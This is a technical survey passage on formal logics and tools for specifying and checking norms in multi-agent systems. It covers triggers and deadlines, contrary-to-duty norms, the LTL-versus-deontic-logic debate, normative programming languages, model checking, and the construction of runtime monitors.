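The order in which a designer adds norms can change the result. The logic also has norms of the form (φ, −v, R), which remove a violation atom and can serve as exceptions. Suppose a station bans everyone from being inside but exempts its staff, and neither norm can be repaired. If the ban is added first, it marks everyone inside, and the exemption then removes the mark from the staff. If the exemption is added first, there is no mark to remove, so the ban later marks the staff too. Because each update applies to the system as the previous updates left it, anyone who adds a new ban has to add the old exceptions again afterwards.

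Each update also doubles the number of states, so ten norms can produce 1,024 copies of each original state. However, a computer can decide whether any given formula of this logic is always true, because Knobbout and colleagues show how to translate it into an equivalent formula without norm updates. They leave norms with deadlines to future work.

### Triggers and deadlines

Many prohibitions start when something happens and end at some later point. The Journal of Applied Logics survey writes such a norm as (cond, P(φ), d, san). The trigger is cond, P(φ) means that φ is prohibited, d is the deadline, and san is the sanction. The norm comes into force in a state where cond holds, and stays in force even if cond becomes false. If the run reaches a state with d before any state with φ, the agents have obeyed the norm. If φ comes first, they have violated it and san becomes true. In LTL with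 past operators, a state contains a violation if:

φ ∧ ¬d ∧ (cond ∨ previous ((¬φ ∧ ¬d) since (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

The first two parts require that the forbidden thing is true now and the deadline is not. The bracket requires that the norm is in force, meaning that the trigger is true now, or that it was true earlier and neither the forbidden thing nor the deadline has been true from then up to the previous state.

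*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rescue team that may not build a shelter within three time units of detecting an earthquake shock. Suppose the ban instead ends with an all-clear. The following two runs contain the same events and differ only in whether the team starts building before or after the all-clear.

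| State | First run | Status of the norm | Second run | Status of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | not in force | nothing | not in force |
| 2 | shock | in force | shock | in force |
| 3 | nothing | in force | nothing | in force |
| 4 | building starts | violated | all-clear | obeyed |
| 5 | all-clear | not in force | building starts | not in force |

In state 4 of the first run, building starts and there is no all-clear. No building start or all-clear occurred between the shock in state 2 and state 4, so the formula is true. In state 5 of the second run, building also starts without an all-clear in that state, but the formula is false because there was an all-clear in state 4, after the shock.

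If building starts in the same state as the all-clear, the survey's formula does not count it as a violation, because the formula contains ¬d. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a different formula, which for a prohibition comes to "eventually (cond ∧ (¬d until φ))". "Until" requires ¬d only in the states before φ, so this formula does count it as a violation. Either convention is reasonable, but a designer who takes a formula from the literature should check which one it follows.

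The two also count repeated violations differently. In the survey, a norm lapses once an agent violates it, unless the trigger is true again. A team that starts a second shelter before the all-clear therefore commits no further violation. This sensibly avoids fining a passenger ten times for ten steps on the platform, but it gives the rescue team no reason to stop after the first shelter. Neufeld and colleagues keep such a norm in force until its deadline, so an agent can violate it many times.

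When actions take time, a ban with a numerical deadline can cover starting the action before the deadline, or only starting and finishing it before then. The definition by Shams and colleagues lets the designer choose. In their scenario, building a shelter takes four time units. If the deadline is three units and the ban covers only finished shelters, nobody can violate it, because no shelter can be finished in time.

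Deadlines also become ambiguous when the trigger recurs. If a second shock comes two time units after the first, "three units after the shock" could refer to either. A related problem is matching each violation to its own deadline, for which *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) proposes labelling each violation with the time it occurred. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) gives the example of a ban on parking from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it ends, which can apply several times a day. It also notes that in some formalisms an agent can fulfil an obligation with something it did before the obligation arose, so last month's payment might count towards this month's bill. The survey's definitions avoid this because they depend only on states from the trigger onwards.

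### Norms about what to do after a violation

Some norms apply only because an agent has broken another one. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty norms, and they have caused more trouble in deontic logic than any other kind. Meyer and colleagues give a version for software:

1. The program should run without errors.
2. When an error occurs, the program should issue a warning.
3. When no error occurs, it should not issue one.
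4. An error has occurred.

These four statements are consistent, but a natural translation into standard deontic logic is not. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal alternative to the current state. By statement 1, no ideal alternative contains an error, so by statement 3 none contains a warning. But by statement 4 there is an error, so by statement 2 every ideal alternative contains a warning. The logic requires at least one ideal alternative, which would have to both contain a warning and not contain one.

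For norms about states, Meyer and colleagues solve this with several obligation operators, each with its own set of ideal alternatives. "There should be no warning" and "there should be a warning" then use different operators and do not conflict. For norms about actions, dynamic logic can use the order of events. If an agent should do α, should do β after α, and should not do β after any other action, the two instructions about β apply in different states.

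This is less helpful if both actions happen at once. The standard example is a rule against murder, with a second rule that anyone who murders should do it gently. Murdering gently implies murdering, so in standard deontic logic a murderer who ought to murder gently also ought to murder.

A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty because it only has to report which norms the agents have broken. In the software example, it can use one violation atom for an error, another for an error without a warning, and a third for a warning without an error. If there is both an error and a warning, only the first atom is true, and there is no contradiction.

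Contrary-to-duty norms can also form chains. In an example from the Journal of Applied Logics survey, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else with 5% interest within 15 days, or else with 10% interest within a month. A designer can build this from conditional norms with deadlines by making the sanction of each norm the trigger of the next. Missing the first deadline makes "owes 5% interest" true, which triggers the second obligation.

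### The dispute over temporal logic

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
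3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds of information at the same time, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. That excuses collecting the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to do so, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

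Governatori translates the act into LTL by expressing a prohibition as "always not". Deontic logicians usually define a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and "not always not" is the same as "eventually", so a permission to collect becomes "the organisation will eventually collect". The rule for medical information then has two halves. If the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information, and if it eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information. The organisation in the example satisfies both halves, because it did collect personal information. It also satisfies the formula for the first two sections, because it destroyed what it had collected. The formulas therefore wrongly classify its behaviour as compliant.

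This translation also fails in simpler cases. An organisation that obtains a court order and then collects nothing violates the formula for the permission, because it never does what it was permitted to do. An organisation that uses its court order to collect only personal information violates the second half of the medical rule.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blamed these results on the translation of "permitted" as "eventually happens", and repeated the reply in their 2018 survey. They wrote LTL formulas that describe the runs directly. With A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information, a run violates the act if:

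eventually (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬eventually B)))

The first formula describes the runs in which, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The second describes the runs with no unauthorised collection, and the third describes the runs in which the organisation collects personal information illegally but always destroys it later. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three. The organisation's run in Governatori's example satisfies the first, which is the correct result.

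The reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot describe the violations, but its formula is a simplification. The formula does not require the organisation to leave the data unread, and one act of destruction excuses every earlier collection. It also sets no time limit for destroying the data, so someone watching a live system could never be sure that the organisation had failed to destroy it. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would set a limit, and give a formula for leaving the data unread until it is destroyed.

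Governatori had already conceded that the example rules out only one translation. He had also anticipated this kind of reply, and objected that people would first have to work out which norms apply when, and which runs violate them. This objection is partly right, because section 3 of the act refers to a permission, while the formula refers to a court order. Alechina and colleagues had to work out that the two amount to the same thing. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that this affects medical information too. A counts-as rule can solve this particular problem. If "a court order counts as permission" is a separate rule and the formula refers only to permission, a new ground for permission requires one new rule and no change to the formula.

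Governatori also thought that checking a system against such formulas would be uninformative, because they would come from the system's own runs. This objection does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, which come from the act and can be tested on any system. The paradox is also not a reason to return to standard deontic logic, since Governatori says it arises there too.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni later proved, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that no LTL formula can represent an obligation in the way that a deontic operator does. Suppose there were such a formula, true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation, and that its negation were true on exactly the runs that comply with the absence of the obligation. Nobody can violate the absence of an obligation, so every run complies with it, and the negation is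 true on every run. But the formula is also true on any run that complies with the obligation, which is a contradiction. LTL can still often describe the compliant runs, which is all that Alechina and colleagues attempted.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni also automate the reasoning that Governatori thought people would have to do. For every combination of facts, their program uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic with exceptions to determine which obligations apply. It then produces an LTL formula that requires the agent to avoid every combination in which an obligation is unfulfilled. If the law changes, the designer edits the rules and runs the program again. Each run takes a lot of computation, since 20 facts already give more than a million combinations.

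It also works less well for norms about actions. If a car must stop at a red light, the basic program marks every state with a red light as bad, because the car has not stopped yet. It also misses violations of a ban on drinking while driving, because the state shows only that the agent is driving. An extended version adds information about actions, but the paper reports that it handles them imperfectly and still has problems with contrary-to-duty norms. The privacy act contains a contrary-to-duty norm, so the dispute is not entirely settled in favour of LTL.

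The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, which trains agents to follow norms in the game Pac-Man, accepts that LTL "struggles to model norms directly". As a practical solution, it uses formulas for violations, in the spirit of Anderson, with separate formulas for exceptions. It also gives a reason to describe violations instead of compliance in training: an agent complies with a norm even while the norm is not in force, so one rewarded for compliance may prolong the game to collect more rewards.

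LTL is adequate for a monitor if someone can state what a violation looks like, but it is a poor choice for expressing the law if permissions and exceptions interact and change often.

### Languages that run

In such cases, a designer may prefer a language in which the norms are a program. Some of these languages are based on the event calculus, in which an event can make a fact true, and the fact stays true until another event makes it false. For example, buying a ticket makes "has a ticket" true, and using the ticket makes it false. This makes it easy to track which norms are in force as events arrive.

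Answer set programming suits problems with many possible solutions. The programmer writes rules that describe a solution, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Shams and colleagues use it to plan for the rescue team, whose agent weighs the value of its goals against the penalties for breaking norms. Organising a survivors' camp is worth 18 points, and building the shelter too soon after a shock carries a penalty of 5. If the team can organise a camp only by building early, and the plans are otherwise equal, the agent will break the norm. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to raise the penalty above 18 or make the action impossible.

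2OPL, the Organisation Oriented Programming Language, is meant for running a system and enforcing its norms. Like the station program, a 2OPL program consists mainly of an initial state, the effects of actions, norms and sanctions. The interpreter repeatedly observes the agents' actions, works out their effects and applies the norms by imposing sanctions or blocking actions. According to the Journal of Applied Logics survey, 2OPL's exact semantics are an advantage because designers can prove properties of a program before they run it. However, the program must control how the agents' actions affect their shared environment, which is realistic for a trading site but less so for cars on a public road.

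eFLINT is a language for laws, contracts and organisational policies. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, look back on its development. An eFLINT program declares types of facts, acts and duties. In one simplified example, the act is helping to contract a marriage. The program lists who may perform it and for whom, and performing it ends the "marriage attempt" and creates a "valid marriage".

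The language distinguishes what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what it has the legal power to do, which simpler notations tend to merge. Signing a purchase agreement, for example, exercises legal power because it creates a duty to pay. An employee might have this power without permission to use it. The signature would then break a rule, but the company would still have to pay. With a violation atom alone, a designer could record the broken rule but would have to add the duty to pay separately.

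van Binsbergen and colleagues describe 11 software systems that use eFLINT, for purposes such as controlling access to data and checking compliance at runtime. Most are experiments, but an industrial partner maintains one as a working service. This shows that the language is versatile, though its own developers carried out the evaluation. They also say that it is unsuitable for legal experts, who are supposed to write in a simpler language called FLINT while software experts handle eFLINT. Nor can it remove the need for judgement. People still have to decide what a law means and which facts of a case fit its terms, and they may disagree about both. Its semantics does not yet include probabilities or continuous quantities such as clocks.

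These languages are most useful when norms change often, refer to many people or objects, or create new duties. For a single safety rule such as the one about the door, a temporal formula is shorter and easier to check. However, the computation needed to check it against every possible run can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

| Option | What it expresses well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
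| Counts-as rules | Forbidden states and facts created by rules | The designer must store past states and actions as extra facts |
| Dynamic logic | Which results of an action are violations | It cannot record that an agent actually performed the action |
| LTL | The order of events in a run | Someone has to work out permissions and exceptions first |
| Logic of norm change | New norms, exceptions and repairs | Each norm doubles the number of states, and there are no deadlines |
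| Conditional norms with deadlines | Triggers, deadlines and sanctions | Ties and repeated triggers need explicit conventions |
| Answer set programming | Plans that weigh goals against penalties | The designer must put a number on every goal and violation |
| 2OPL | Fines and blocked actions in a running system | The program must control the effects of the agents' actions |
| eFLINT | Permissions, duties and legal powers | It takes software experts to write, and people to interpret the law and the facts |

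## Checking a set of norms before the system runs

A designer can test a set of norms on a model before any agent starts. The designer should check first whether agents can obey all the norms together, then whether the system as modelled contains violations, and finally whether enforcing the norms achieves the system's objective. The order matters because conflicting norms guarantee violations, and the designer needs to know where the violations are to work out the effect of a fine or a barrier.

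### Can agents obey all the norms together?

The Journal of Applied Logics survey gives the example of a car that is forbidden to park at a place where it has to load cargo. It also describes a consistency test for electronic institutions, which are systems such as online marketplaces where rules govern how agents interact. The test looks for a possible record of interactions in which nobody has done anything forbidden and no obligation is still open. If the norms refer to a finite number of people and objects, a computer can always determine whether such a record exists.

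Passing this test is a weak guarantee, because a record in which very little happens can satisfy it. Suppose customers must pay within a day of ordering, nobody may pay before the goods arrive, and delivery takes three days. The set passes because nobody breaks a norm if nobody orders, but anyone who does order will have to break one of the two norms. So the test is worth repeating from every state in which an obligation has just arisen.

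If the norms conflict, a program can look for a maximal consistent subset, which is a group of norms that agents can obey together, but not if any other norm from the set is added. In one of the survey's examples, an agent going to a conference is obliged to book a cheap room and to book a room near the venue, but believes that no nearby hotel is cheap. Each obligation alone is a maximal consistent subset. A program can find both subsets, but someone has to decide which obligation matters more.

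For agents with deadlines, the problem resembles scheduling. Agents written in the language N2APL work out which of their plans fit into the available time. Under certain assumptions, this takes polynomial time.

### Does the model contain violations?

Model checking is an automatic way to determine whether a model satisfies a formula. Take a simplified version of the underground station, in which the only ticket machine is on the platform:

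| State | Passenger is | Has a ticket | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | outside | no | wait (stay in 1), enter (to 2) |
| 2 | on the platform | no | buy a ticket (to 3), embark (to 4) |
| 3 | on the platform | yes | embark (to 5) |
| 4 | in the train | no | ride (stay in 4) |
| 5 | in the train | yes | ride (stay in 5) |

The norm forbids being in the train without a ticket. To find out whether a passenger can break it, the designer checks this formula in state 1:

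on some continuation, eventually (in the train ∧ ¬has a ticket)

The checker starts with the smallest parts of the formula and labels the states where each is true. "In the train" is true in states 4 and 5, and "¬has a ticket" in states 1, 2 and 4, so the part in brackets is true only in state 4. The checker then works backwards. State 2 has a step to state 4, so it gets the label for the whole formula, and so does state 1, which has a step to state 2. State 3 leads only to state 5, so it gets no label. Since the starting state has the label, a violation is possible. Following the labels forwards shows that it happens when the passenger enters and then embarks.

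This formula belongs to CTL, the logic about possible continuations. Each part of a CTL formula takes roughly one pass through the model, so the time is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Other logics ask different questions at different costs, which the survey lists:

| Logic | What a formula can ask | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Does some continuation, or every continuation, have a property? | Proportional to model size times formula length |
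| LTL | Does every run follow a certain pattern? | Proportional to model size for a fixed formula, but exponential in formula length |
| ATL | Can a group ensure a result whatever the others do? | Polynomial |

In the station, a passenger can get into the train, but "eventually in the train" is false as an LTL property, because in one run the passenger waits outside forever. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only polynomial memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. This is often tolerable because norms tend to be short and models large.

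The size of the model is usually the bigger problem, because each independent fact can double the number of states. Checking ATL can also be slow even though it takes polynomial time, because the model has to list a result for every joint action in every state.

### Does enforcement achieve the objective?

Adding norms and their enforcement to a model is called a normative update. In the simplest version, a norm is a set of forbidden transitions, and the update deletes them from the model. The designer then checks whether the remaining model meets the objective. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) uses this version of the update.

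Suppose the station's operator wants to prevent fare dodging while still letting people travel with a ticket. The operator installs gates that keep anyone without a ticket off the platform. In the model, this deletes the step from state 1 to state 2. The gates prevent fare dodging, but the ticket machine is behind them, so passengers can't buy a ticket to travel and can only wait outside.

Ågotnes and colleagues assume that a normative system never disables every transition out of a state. Norms can satisfy this assumption and still make the goal unreachable, because they may leave the agents able only to wait. The designer has to check separately that the harm is impossible and that the goal can still be reached.

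Replacing the gates with a ten-euro fine for being on the platform without a ticket does not help much. The update then keeps every step and marks state 2 with a fine. Both the honest passenger and the fare dodger have to pass through state 2, so they pay the same fine. A better norm forbids boarding without a ticket:

| Enforcement | Can passengers ride without a ticket? | Can they ride with a ticket? |
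|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Gates at the platform | no | no |
| Fine on the platform | yes, for one fine | yes, for one fine |
| Barrier at the train door | no | yes |

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), extended this method to norms with triggers and deadlines. Deleting transitions is not enough for these norms because the same step can violate a norm on one run but not on another, as with the rescue team's shelter, and the current state may not record the earlier events that determine which. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the model into a tree in which each node represents a whole history. They add a sanction to every node where an agent violates a norm, and for regimented norms they remove every run that contains a violation.

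They also extend CTL and ATL with limits on sanctions. A designer can check whether some run reaches the goal without any sanction, or whether agents can cause a certain harm only by incurring more than a given number of fines. In the station with the platform fine, no run reaches the goal without a sanction, but some run reaches it with only one fine.

Checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete, even for the version based on CTL, because the checker has to remember which norms are in force. In the proof, an agent chooses "true" or "false" for a series of variables, and the norms penalise it for contradicting an earlier choice. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion possible combinations of choices. Alechina and colleagues mention a more practical algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the limit on sanctions and polynomial in the size of the model.

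Modelling regimentation by removing every run that contains a violation can hide cases where an agent gets stuck. This also removes any earlier step that leads only to violations, whereas a real barrier lets the agent take that step and then blocks it from going further.

Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009) produced such a case in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. They put the original station program into Maude, a language for running formal specifications, which comes with an LTL model checker. The passenger's fixed plan was to enter and then embark without buying a ticket. The checker confirmed that anyone on the platform without a ticket eventually pays a fine. It also found, as expected, that the passenger could get into the train without a ticket as long as the blocking rule was switched off. With the rule switched on, the checker confirmed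 the safety property that nobody rides without a ticket. Checking that property alone would not have shown that the passenger was now stuck on the platform, unable to continue the plan.

The outcome can also depend on how often the program applies the norms. In another of Aştefănoaei and colleagues' examples, a driver runs a red light, and the automatic fine overdraws the driver's account, which breaks the bank's rules. If the program checks for violations once after each action and then imposes sanctions, it doesn't check whether a sanction has caused another violation before the next action. Repeating both steps until nothing changes catches these further violations, but with badly written rules the repetition may never end.

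### Writing the update as a formula

The methods above apply updates outside the logic, whereas the 2025 Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), by Galimullin and colleagues, makes them part of the formula. The formula [π]φ means that φ is true after the change π. A change is a sequence of elementary steps, each of which sets a fact in a named state, redirects the result of a joint action, or adds a state. To regiment a joint action, the designer redirects it to the state where it started. A sanctioning norm takes more steps. For example, the fine for failing to cooperate in their two-state game requires 13.

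The same game shows that regimentation can shift power between agents. At first, the system leaves its initial state only if both agents choose a or both choose b, so neither agent alone can keep it there. If the designer blocks the joint action in which both choose a, either agent can keep the system in that state by always choosing a, since only a joint choice of b still leads out.

Model checking for LAMB takes polynomial time. This is consistent with the PSPACE result for norms with deadlines, because a LAMB formula has to list every change to the model. If a norm depends on past events, the designer first has to add states that record them, and the number of added states may grow exponentially.

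LAMB can also express the reverse problem, in which the designer states an objective and asks whether any change up to a given size would achieve it. Galimullin and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed change is easy to check but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. They left algorithms for constructing a suitable change to future work.

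### When only some agents comply

Deleting a transition can represent a barrier that stops everyone or a rule that everyone chooses to obey. The second interpretation requires a much stronger assumption, which *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) makes explicit. Its logic replaces CTL's "on all paths" with "obligatory under normative system n", and "on some path" with "permitted under n". For example, if n forbids boarding without a ticket, then "no one ever rides without a ticket" is obligatory under n, because it is true on every path that complies with n. It may be false on paths that violate n.

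Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, called compliance one of the most important and most ignored issues for normative systems. They pointed out that agents may also break a norm by accident, for instance because a message fails to arrive. A designer can test whether the system's objective still holds when only a chosen group of agents, called a coalition, follows the norm. To do this, the designer removes the coalition members' forbidden actions from the model and leaves the other agents unrestricted. If the objective still holds, that group's compliance is enough.

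In Pedersen and colleagues' example, task 1 succeeds if 80–90% of the agents choose it, and task 2 succeeds if 20–60% do. A coordinated group of 60% can decide which task succeeds if another 20% obey a ban on task 2 and a further 10% obey a ban on task 1, whatever the last 10% do. If the whole group chooses task 1, 80–90% of all agents work on it, and if half the group chooses task 2, 40–50% of all agents work on that. With only 30% complying, no norm that bans the same actions for everyone could give the group this choice.

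Checking every possible coalition quickly becomes impractical, since 20 agents can form more than a million of them. Even a single check can require a lot of computation because of the number of joint actions. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this second problem for anonymous games, in which the result depends only on how many agents choose each action. For 100 agents with two actions each, the model needs 101 cases per state instead of 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions.

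When norms treat agents differently, it matters who does what, but the checker still only needs to know whether the group can supply a given number of agents for each action without breaking any bans. By Hall's marriage theorem, it can if, for every set of actions, enough agents are allowed to take at least one action in the set. Suppose ten agents comply and two of them may not choose task 2. Then nine agents cannot work on task 2, because only eight are allowed to. The number of tests depends on the number of actions, not the number of agents, so model checking takes polynomial time when the number of actions is fixed.

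Many systems are not anonymous. In the office example, the robots start in different places, so it matters which of them moves.

### Checking real agent programs

A model of actions and states leaves out how the agents decide what to do. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer used the MCAPL framework to check norms together with complete agent programs. Their test case was the dining philosophers, a standard problem about shared resources. Agents sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two chopsticks to eat. If every agent picks up the chopstick on its right and waits for the one on its left, none of them ever eats.

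The norm is that odd-numbered agents pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that breaks it loses its food, and an agent without food that has put down both sticks gets a new portion. To save time, Dennis and colleagues reduced the usual five agents to three. They tested the norm on agents that followed it, on agents that all picked up their right stick first, and on agents that acted almost at random, with at most five actions each:

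| Property | Obedient agents | All start with the right stick | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all hold their right sticks, or all hold their left, one has already eaten | true (40 minutes) | false (2 minutes) | false (16 seconds) |
| No agent that has been punished has food | true (40 minutes) | true (30 minutes) | false (11 seconds) |
| An agent that breaks the norm never has food again or is later rewarded | true (67 minutes) | true (62 minutes) | true (15 hours) |

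The false results came quickly because the checker can stop at the first counterexample, while a true result requires it to explore every possibility. The longest check covered 256,049 states, which is few for a model checker, but it was slow because each step between states meant running a lot of Java code on a special virtual machine.

The second property fails for random agents because of a loophole in the rules. A punished agent can put down its sticks without having eaten, which counts as good behaviour and earns it a new portion. Agents in the other two groups never put down a stick before eating, so they never exploit the loophole.

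The work also uncovered a bug. At first, the system sent no reply to an agent that tried to pick up a stick another agent was holding. In some runs, an agent written to follow the norm assumed it had the stick, reached for the other one, and so broke the norm. Dennis and colleagues note that the bug would have been hard to find without access to the agents' programs, because the property that revealed it does not hold for agents in general.

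### When the agents are unknown

In an open system, the cautious approach is to assume that visiting agents may do anything physically possible. If the check then shows that a certain harm cannot occur in any run, the result holds for every visiting agent, whatever its program. This approach works well for gates and barriers.

Checking norms in advance is much less informative when agents are free to break them. The model will nearly always contain violations, and the designer does not learn how often they will happen. Proving that an agent can reach the goal without a fine, or that fare dodging always leads to a ten-euro fine, does not show that any agent will take that route or be deterred by the fine.

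Alternatively, Dennis and colleagues suggest publishing a sample agent that provably follows the norms, as a guide for outside developers. The proof does not cover the developers' own versions, though, and they can change their programs at any time after the check.

Even the cautious approach covers only the actions in the model. If the designer did not think of passengers climbing over the gate, the checker will report that nobody can reach the platform without a ticket.

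## Building a monitor when everything relevant is visible

A monitor checks only the current run, whereas a model checker explores all possible runs. The monitor therefore takes far less computation, and it needs no model of the agents or access to their programs.

To build and use a monitor, the designer chooses which events and facts to record, translates the norm into a program or an automaton, feeds it the run one step at a time, and reads off the verdict. A monitor can work online (while the agents are acting) or offline (from a recording). This section assumes that the monitor receives every event and fact that the norm mentions.

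### Norms about a single step

A norm of the form (C, F, O) needs only a short program:

```
previous = the starting state
for each step of the run:
    observe the joint action and the new state
    if C holds in previous
       and the joint action is in F
       and O holds in the new state:
        report a violation
    previous = the new state
```

For the rule that a robot may not go through the front door at night and leave it open, a run of four steps gives these results:

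| State before | Robot's action | State after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| night, door closed | pass | night, door open | violation |
| night, door open | wait | night, door open | no violation, because the robot did not pass |
| night, door open | pass | day, door open | violation, because it was night when the robot passed |
| day, door open | pass | day, door open | no violation, because it was day |

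The monitor uses only the previous state, the action and the new state. It only has to remember whether C held in the previous state. If the norm has no outcome clause, the monitor can report whether the norm was violated as soon as an agent attempts the action, which matters if someone wants to block the action.

### Norms that need a memory

Norms with triggers and deadlines need more. The rescue team, for example, may not start building a shelter between a shock and the all-clear. The last transition alone does not show whether there was a shock earlier, so the monitor has to record that the norm is in force:

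```
in force = no
for each new state:
    if there is a shock: in force = yes
    if there is an all-clear: in force = no
    if in force and building starts:
        report a violation
        in force = no
```

This program handles ties and repeated violations as the Journal of Applied Logics survey does. To handle them as Neufeld and colleagues do, the designer moves the all-clear test to the end of the loop and deletes the last line.

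If the ban lasts three time units instead, the monitor needs a counter that restarts at each new shock. One counter is enough because only the latest shock matters. To check an obligation to answer every request within three time units, the monitor needs a separate counter for each open request.

### Three verdicts

If these programs report nothing, the agents may have become unable to break the norm, or they may simply not have broken it yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, separate the two cases. Given the prefix observed so far, their monitor has three possible verdicts:

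- "violated" if no continuation of the prefix complies with the norm
- "satisfied" if every continuation complies
- "inconclusive" if some continuations comply and others do not

A standing prohibition, such as the door rule, can never receive the verdict "satisfied" on a finite prefix. However long the robots have complied, one could leave the door open the next night, so some continuation violates the norm. The robots could also comply forever, so the verdict is inconclusive until someone breaks the rule. It stays inconclusive even if a new lock has made a violation physically impossible, because the definition considers every continuation one could write down, even those the system cannot produce.

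An obligation without a deadline has the opposite problem. If a borrower must return a book eventually, the monitor can report that the borrower has returned it, but never that the borrower has failed to. For some norms, the monitor can never give a definite verdict. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its charger forever can always start or stop complying later. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 LTL formulas from a collection of practical specifications and found 43 impossible to monitor for this reason.

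Many tasks do end, though, and a standing prohibition can then be satisfied. If a norm covers only one task and the designer records the end of that task as an event, an agent that has not broken the norm by then has complied with it. Some software for language-model agents relies on tasks ending. *AgentLTL* (2026) models its rules on an earlier language for finite runs and uses them both to evaluate recordings and to check live agents. *MENTOR* (2026) treats finishing as an action that an agent can attempt, and blocks it while the agent has something left to do.

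### Turning a formula into an automaton

For a norm written in LTL, a program can construct the monitor automatically. Suppose an AI agent that repairs computer systems may not apply a fix before it has made a checkpoint, which is a saved copy that people can restore if the fix goes wrong. The formula is:

¬fix until checkpoint

This formula has the same form as the main example of Bauer and colleagues, in which a C++ program should not start new threads before it has finished initialising. Strictly, "until" also requires a checkpoint to happen eventually, so an agent that never does anything would violate the formula. This does not affect the monitor, whose verdict on an idle agent stays inconclusive because the agent could always make a checkpoint later.

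The construction uses Büchi automata. Such an automaton consists of states with arrows between them, and it accepts an infinite run if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. There are four steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts the runs that comply with the norm, and another that accepts the runs that violate it.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it could still accept some infinite run.
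3. Convert both into deterministic automata for finite prefixes, in which each event leads to exactly one state. One now shows whether the run can still comply, and the other whether it can still violate the norm.
4. Run the two side by side and merge any states that always lead to the same verdicts.

If the run can no longer comply, the verdict is "violated". If it can no longer violate the norm, the verdict is "satisfied". For the checkpoint norm, running the automata side by side gives four states, and merging leaves three:

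| State | Verdict | After a checkpoint | After a fix without a checkpoint | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | inconclusive | Safe | Broken | Waiting |
| Safe | satisfied | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Broken | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If an agent reads some logs, makes a checkpoint and then applies a fix, the monitor moves from Waiting to Safe and stays there. If the agent applies the fix first, the monitor moves to Broken, and a later checkpoint does not change that.

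The construction always gives the earliest possible verdict, even when the norm is badly written. Suppose a rule requires an agent that applies a fix both to log it in the next step and not to log it in that step. Once the agent applies the fix, it is certain to violate the rule, and this monitor reports the violation immediately. Some other methods track each requirement separately, so they would detect the contradiction only one step later or, with other wordings of the rule, never.

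In the worst case, the automaton for a formula of length n can need on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, because building the Büchi automata can take space exponential in n and making them deterministic can add a second exponential. No algorithm can avoid this for every formula. For example, suppose each message carries a ten-digit binary code, and after an alarm agents may use only codes that someone used before it. The monitor has to record which of the 1,024 codes have appeared, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations.

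Real norms are rarely like this. For the 54 formulas in the collection that could be monitored, the number of states was about equal to the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues also avoid the second exponential by having their program track all the states the original automata could currently be in, instead of building the deterministic automaton in advance. This saves memory but takes more work at each step.

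One-step norms avoid the problem. The monitor evaluates C, F and O only on the current step, however long they are, and stores whether C held. The automaton needs just three states: C held in the last state, C did not hold, and an agent has broken the norm. A single automaton for a hundred such norms could have too many states to build, but a program can store a hundred yes-or-no values instead.

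### Monitoring contracts and business rules

Contracts and business rules often concern many customers and orders at once, and they mention exact times. An automaton for a fixed list of facts is awkward for such rules, because each new order creates new obligations.

*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, develops a framework that they first presented in 2009. Observers report on the agents' behaviour, and separate monitors compare these reports with a small transition network for each norm to determine whether the agents have fulfilled or violated it. The designer can add a norm by supplying another network, without changing the monitoring program. However, the monitors' verdicts are only as reliable as the observers' reports.

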